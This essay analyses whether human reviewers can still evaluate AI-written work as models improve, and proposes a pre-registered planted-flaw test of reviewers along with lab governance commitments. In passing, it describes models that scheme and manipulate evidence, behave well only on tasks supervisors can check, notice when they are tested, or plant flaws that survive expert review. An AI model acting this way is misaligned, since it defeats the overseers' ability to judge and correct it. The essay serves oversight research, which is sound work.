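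The most speculative part of the argument is that safety research may come to rely on reasoning people can't follow, perhaps because it uses concepts unlike any human ones. In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that models weren't really superhuman yet and that people could still read and understand their outputs. Once that is no longer true on many tasks, he expects alignment work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

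### Reasons to expect the scores to carry over

Checking work is often easier than doing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) notes that spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose between phones they couldn't build. He argues that the same is true of research, including alignment research. An AI assistant can make checking even easier by pointing to a suspected bug, since confirming a bug takes less skill than finding it.

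The principle has exceptions, such as encryption, where scrambling a message is much easier than breaking the code. Even when checking is easier than doing, it can still be too hard for the person who has to do it. In the same talk, Leike said that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate doesn't rise as AI improves. AI assistance may not solve this problem. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone split the job into small pieces and AIs debated each point for them.

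A stronger reason for optimism is that experiments and proofs can correct people's judgments. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear quantitative measure improves | Training a model to predict text more accurately |
| Normal science | Experiments, testable predictions or mathematical checks | Biology, physics, mathematics, experiments on AI behaviour |
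| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing, with no test available when the verdict is due | Philosophy, futurism, untested safety strategies |

The categories depend on which checks are available, not on how much imagination the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because others could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

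Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research is normal science, and that people evaluate normal science fairly well. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can rerun a model quickly under many conditions and examine its internals. He proposes automating this experimental work first and using it to improve the evaluation of conceptual research. Leike is similarly hopeful in a 2026 essay, where he says that researchers can now measure progress in several areas of alignment. He adds that developers need only build an AI researcher about as good as a human one, and that people in the field should be able to read its work.

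This answers part of the UK argument. Bowkis and colleagues don't deny that experiments help, but someone still has to decide what an experiment shows about a future model, and Carlsmith agrees that combining the evidence into a safety case is partly conceptual. Similarly, software can check a formal proof that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't confirm that the assumptions describe the model a company is about to release. A commenter on Leike's essay adds that even work that looks clear-cut involves many small judgments, such as which results to plot and which patterns to mention, so reviewers can't separate out the judgments and check only those.

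It is also possible that skill on checkable tasks generalises to uncheckable ones. The best-known experiments on this use a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels examples, a stronger model learns from those labels, and researchers compare the result with what the stronger model achieves when it learns from correct labels. A common measure is the performance gap recovered:

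PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (best accuracy − supervisor's accuracy),

where the best accuracy is the stronger model's after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the best possible result is 90%, PGR is 50%.

In his 2024 talk, Leike reported promising results from OpenAI on a range of language tasks, where students clearly outperformed their supervisors. On reward modelling, students hardly improved on their supervisors at all. Leike said that anyone who had seen only the first set of results would have expected the method to work much better on the second. Both sets of tasks had known answers, so the researchers could see the difference. On uncheckable work they could not have. (A small model is also an imperfect substitute for a person, as Leike notes.)

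In January 2026 he still reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although Anthropic's research on scalable oversight had focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks with known answers don't benefit from extra reasoning, so the methods had nothing to improve. If so, the checkable fuzzy tasks may be too different from the uncheckable ones to be good practice for them.

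### Extrapolating across levels of difficulty

The best available test is to see how performance changes as tasks get harder. Carlsmith describes it for AI models. If people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1, see whether it does well on level 2, and take the result as evidence about level 3. A developer could test evaluators in a similar way:

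1. Sort tasks with known answers into levels according to how hard they are to check.
2. Measure the evaluators' discrimination at the lower levels and use the trend to predict the next one.
3. Test them at that level and compare the result with the prediction.
4. If the prediction was good, extend the trend one level beyond the last known answers.

In this invented example, evaluators see 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs at each level.

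| Level | Approved correct outputs | Approved wrong outputs | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| 2 | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 4, after the prediction | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| 5, no known answers | | | Unknown |

A straight line through the first three levels correctly predicts 30 points at level 4, and it predicts 20 points at level 5. With only levels 1 to 3, the 95% interval for the level 5 prediction runs from about −5 to 45 points, so it includes zero. Adding level 4 narrows it to about 6 to 34. These intervals cover only chance variation and assume the line stays straight. If level 5 contains a new kind of error that evaluators can't see, discrimination could be zero even though the trend looked smooth.

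Researchers can extend the range of checkable work by using answers that become known later. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialties would try to reproduce the results using the model, and the researchers would compare the physicists' conclusions with the originals. Forecasts of events after a model's training cutoff can be checked in much the same way. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests on completed research projects too recent for the model to have learned about, with non-experts and AI agents working in different kinds of teams. More such projects are available for an older model because its training ended earlier, but its errors are less like those of current models.

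These tests are closer to real research than exam questions are, because they require choosing methods and interpreting evidence. For conceptual work, Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, or using narrow questions on which philosophers largely agree. But projects with known outcomes are ones that somebody could settle, and open questions may be harder to judge. Waiting for an outcome also takes time, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

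A bad trend is more informative than a good one. If evaluators' discrimination has fallen to zero at the hardest checkable level, a developer has little reason to trust them on similar but harder work. If discrimination is still high there, the developer has some reason to trust them on slightly harder work of the same kind from the same model. But if every level came from experiments or mathematics, the trend can't show that they will do well on conceptual work, which differs in kind as well as difficulty.

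Good scores on checkable work also cannot show that evaluators will do equally well with a more capable model. Carlsmith compares the problem to a detective who believes an alibi partly because it is so detailed that the suspect seems unlikely to have invented all of it. This reasoning is sound for most suspects but would fail with one clever enough to make up the details. Reviewers may likewise depend on assumptions about what a model can fake, and a better model can make those assumptions false even if the reviewers work exactly as before.

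Extrapolating from checkable work fails if a model behaves well only when people can check what it does. Carlsmith says that extrapolation doesn't work for a scheming model that manipulates the evidence. In 2023, Leike described a simpler version of the danger, in which a model learns to tell which tasks its supervisors can evaluate and behaves differently on the others. The developer would then see good results at every checkable level, however many it tested.

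A developer can also make the trend look flatter by choosing what counts as difficult. If it sorts tasks by how hard they are to do, it can fill the top level with mathematics problems that take experts days to solve but have answers anyone can verify in a minute. Discrimination will stay high at every level, because the tasks get harder for the model to do but not for the evaluators to check. Timing independent experts while they check a sample from each level would reveal this.

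## Fixing the measurement rules before the results are known

Most ways of gaming these indicators depend on someone making a choice after seeing the results, or with a good idea of what they will be. A developer has much less room to do this if it writes down the measurement rules first, states which result would count as failure, and lets someone else hold the answers. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for the same reason.

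### What the developers have promised

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets something close to a threshold for the failure of human evaluation. It sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. One example of Tier 2 is a model that can insert subtle flaws that "survive expert review". In Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading human control.

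The Tier 2 example resembles a planted-flaw test in which the model plants the flaws. But OpenAI doesn't say how many flaws or experts the test would need, or what share of the flaws would have to go undetected, so two people could disagree about whether the same results put a model in the tier. OpenAI also calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. The framework doesn't include a test of human reviewers or a catch rate.

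For some dangerous capabilities, OpenAI chooses test scores in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. These scores inform the final decision, which is still a "holistic judgment" about all the evidence. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. It could list a failed test of its reviewers among them.

OpenAI's older thresholds apply to models, not evaluators. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to "High" and "Critical" levels of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It treats a model's ability to undermine safeguards, or to underperform on purpose, as a subject for further research.

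OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about how risky the run is, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines ask for people as well as AI agents to review training data, and for developers to set thresholds that block progress when models recognise too often that they are being tested.

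That last guideline is a useful precedent. A test means little if the model knows it is being tested, and OpenAI is prepared to set a level at which this becomes unacceptable. A manual review of training data also means little if the reviewers can't tell good data from bad. But the guidelines that the blogger thezvi lists in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* include some on dissents, approvals by senior staff and audits, and none on the reviewers' accuracy.

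OpenAI has since put more weight on monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes measuring it during training and before deployment. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by December the company was proposing that developers agree on shared capability limits, and that the criteria for passing the first limit focus on monitorability. But the monitor need not be a person. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which alert people to likely violations. A model could therefore score well on monitorability after people could no longer judge its work.

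Anthropic has promised to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for egregious conflicts with its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It will describe the process in its Risk Reports. The check aims to find conflicts that "Claude itself can detect". Since the training data can include human preference labels, this may mean that a model checks people's judgments. That would not test whether people can check the model, and errors that both miss would stay in the data.

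According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on LessWrong, Google DeepMind's framework has bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. This commitment does not specify how to check whether the judgments behind the plan are still reliable. Neither it nor Anthropic's commitment sets a threshold for human evaluation, although either company could have one elsewhere in its policies.

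### A protocol that a developer could use

Suppose a company wants to know whether its reviewers miss more than 30% of the security flaws in AI-written changes to its training code. It could register the settings below with an outside party before the test. The numbers are illustrative.

| Setting | What the company registers |
|---|---|
| Evaluator pool | Everyone who approved at least ten such changes in the past three months; the outside party picks 40 at random |
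| Task source | The current model's changes of under 300 lines; the outside party picks 100 at random for planted flaws and 100 to leave unaltered |
| Time limit | The normal deadline for reviews |
| Tools | The tools that reviewers normally have, including the same version of any AI assistant |
| Scoring rule | A flaw counts as caught only if the reviewer blocks the change and says where the flaw is and why it matters |
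| Exclusions | Only items that a second outside expert finds invalid before anyone sees the verdicts |
| Threshold | Reviewers pass if they miss at most 22 of the 100 flaws and wrongly block at most 15 of the 100 unaltered changes |
| Consequence | If they fail, one human approval is no longer enough to merge such a change |

The test then runs as follows:

1. The outside party publishes the settings with a date and a test number.
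2. It selects the reviewers and changes, has specialists plant the flaws, and keeps the record of where they are.
3. It publishes a hash of that record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record later.
4. Reviewers find the changes in their normal queue. The outside party removes each planted flaw before anyone can use the code.
5. The outside party scores the reviews without knowing who wrote them, and has independent experts check any complaints about unaltered changes.
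6. It publishes the counts for flawed and unaltered changes, whatever the result. It also publishes an entry for every test that the company abandoned.

The outside party also has to know that it is testing the right system. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders currently cannot confirm that an inspected model is the one they are using, or that a test transcript is complete. Registering a hash of the model and having the outside party collect the verdicts directly from the review system would address both problems.

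The threshold of 22 allows for chance. Reviewers who really miss 30% of flaws would miss 22 or fewer out of 100 only about 5% of the time, so such a result is good evidence that the true rate is below 30%. By the same standard, 39 or more misses would be good evidence that the rate is above 30%. A result between 23 and 38 is inconclusive, and the company must decide beforehand how to treat it. The table counts it as a failure, so the company has to prove that its reviewers are good enough.

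Under this rule, even reviewers with an acceptable true miss rate of 25% would fail about seven times in ten. Fewer of them would fail a larger test. OpenAI already accepts a similar burden of proof in a different setting. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

The last row of the table, the consequence of crossing a threshold, is the easiest to leave out. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting how an organisation oversees an AI system, but they list what should happen when effective oversight is impossible as an open question. Without a consequence set in advance, the company would have to decide what to do after a bad result, when it has the most to lose. The consequence also cannot be another approval by the same people. For code, the company could require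 automated tests written independently of the model, or stop using the model for the affected kind of change.

### How much a perfect score proves

Small tests can look much more reassuring than they are. Suppose reviewers catch all 30 planted flaws. If their true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^30. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

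*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

Reviewers who miss nothing in the test could therefore still be missing nearly one flaw in ten. When reviewers miss nothing, dividing 3 by the number of planted flaws gives a rough upper limit on their true miss rate. By that rule, a company would need about 300 planted flaws, and no misses, to show that the rate is below 1%. If one output in 50 has a planted flaw, that takes about 15,000 reviews.

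The calculation assumes that the 30 flaws are separate tests. If the planters made five versions of each of six bugs, and reviewers respond to every version of a bug in the same way, there are only six separate tests. The same formula then allows a miss rate of up to 39%. The calculation also assumes that the company reports every run. Reviewers who miss 9.5% of flaws will get a perfect score about once in 20 attempts, and a company could publish that run and omit the other 19.

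### Who could enforce it

The outside evaluators now entering AI companies are the obvious candidates to run such a test. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. These commitments go further than the developers' earlier safety policies, which, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, only expressed an intention to explore third-party or board oversight.

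Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing four claims: that training did not encourage the models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The fourth claim comes closest to human evaluation, because a person might have to detect the reasoning. Apollo will also see training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems, so it could notice signs that human judgments were failing. But none of the four claims is about how often reviewers approve flawed work. Goodfire's researchers will mainly study the insides of models.

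Employee-level access could include reviewers' logs and ratings, which would make it possible to test the reviewers, but someone would still have to be assigned to do so. thezvi thinks OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's pledge in any case.

The publishing rules in Apollo's agreement suit a planted-flaw test better than they suit much of what Apollo is doing. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If a finding rests on conversations with employees, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An outside party that planted the flaws would have its own record of what reviewers missed, so it wouldn't need anyone's confirmation. The protocol should still give that party the right to publish the counts, because otherwise it might be unable to release a bad result.

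Legal audits are another possibility. Illinois SB 315 requires them from 2028, but they will cover human evaluation only if the law or the company's own rules set requirements for it that an auditor can check. If auditors compare a company's conduct with its published framework, a company that has promised nothing about its reviewers can pass without testing them. OpenAI's governance framework would be a natural place for a promise about reviewers, since it already serves as the company's official framework under California's frontier AI law and as its public summary under the European Union's code of practice. Under the European code, OpenAI also commits to writing and carrying out a plan to correct any breach it finds.

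An industry body could set the same test for every company, and thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create such a body by early 2027. With a shared test, a company that found its own reviewers failing would be at less of a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI makes the same argument for common standards in general, but InfoCom notes that its proposal leaves open how to enforce the capability limits it includes.

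Without outside enforcement, the public depends on employees to report broken rules. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. According to *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* in Financial Express, the company says they mishandled sensitive information and denies punishing them for raising concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Whichever account is right, a public register of tests would make enforcement depend less on employees willing to risk their jobs.

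Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that outside review would stop a dangerous model even if companies agreed to it. He argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a very capable model is safe, so auditors will have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under great pressure to let development continue. Companies could then carry on as before, with the auditors' approval. A count of missed flaws is harder to dispute than a whole safety case, which is a good reason to register such a count. But a company could use a pass on code review to suggest that its wider safety case is sound, so the published result should state what kind of work was tested and when.

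### Objections to committing in advance

A published threshold gives a developer something to aim at. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi argues that no reasonable set of rules can withstand people who are determined to game them. The protocol partly addresses this problem by keeping the test secret while publishing the pass mark. If a company doesn't know which changes contain flaws or who will review them, the most direct way to improve its score is to make its reviewers better at finding that kind of flaw. Ghanem recommends keeping test items confidential and replacing them regularly. Keeping the threshold secret from the public would help little, because the company would still know it.

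The company can still move work outside the test's scope. If the test covers only changes under 300 lines, engineers may start submitting changes of 310 lines. The outside party could publish the share of all AI-written changes that the test covers, so that outsiders could see any drop. With that share published, the objection justifies watching the test's scope but not avoiding a threshold.

Nobody knows the right threshold, either. Zero discrimination is a natural minimum, but a company that waited for it would respond only once its reviewers were useless. Westover makes a similar complaint about safety cases, which he compares to a plan to brake only when the car is close to the cliff. A company can get a better threshold from the amount of harm it is willing to accept:

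highest acceptable miss rate = flaws it can tolerate ÷ flaws that reach reviewers.

Suppose reviewers see 5,000 changes a month and 1% of them, or 50, have a serious flaw. If the company can tolerate missing five of these a month, the highest acceptable miss rate is 10%. If the volume triples and nothing else changes, the highest acceptable rate falls to about 3%. A fixed miss-rate threshold therefore allows more serious flaws through each month as AI output grows.

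This calculation needs an estimate of how many changes are flawed, and how many flaws to tolerate is a value judgment. Ghanem leaves such thresholds to a named person who answers for the system, and accepts that this makes organisations harder to compare. The objection still holds, but it isn't a reason to choose the number later. A company that is unsure of the right threshold before the test will be just as unsure afterwards, when it will also know which threshold it would pass. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a forum post about the company's cybersecurity safeguards, also demands criteria "before the determination, not after". OpenAI's framework called for a halt until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical" standard, but according to the post, OpenAI had never published that standard.

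Fixed tests also become outdated. In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways the existing tests had not covered, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company then used those failures to write new tests. A set of planted flaws can become outdated in the same way.

The method can stay fixed while the contents change. For each new model, the outside party can draw fresh outputs and plant new flaws. Ghanem would repeat the measurement after every change of model or supplier, and after any further training. If the company wants to change the method itself, it should register the new version first and run both versions once, so readers can see how much of any improvement comes from the change. This answers most of the objection, but it doesn't help with errors that nobody has noticed yet.

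The last objection is that outside evaluators may miss the same things as the company's own reviewers. Ghanem points out that organisational independence doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. In a classic software experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The general formula for two checkers is

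chance that both miss = (first miss rate × second miss rate) + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the two tend to struggle with the same cases. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, and that company reviewers and outside experts each miss 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each group misses 30% overall. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 9% of flaws. In fact they both miss 1% of the easy flaws and 25% of the hard ones, which averages 13%. The extra 4 percentage points are the covariance.

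The company can measure this overlap by giving both groups the same flawed outputs, and then choose outsiders who miss different flaws than its own reviewers do. It can also add checks that work differently from human reading, such as software that proves a program has a certain property. But the overlap test covers only flaws that somebody has already identified, and the tools restore independence only for the kinds of error they cover, so this objection remains less fully answered than the others. When a safety assessment depends on judgments that no tool can check, an outside party may have no reliable answers to hold.
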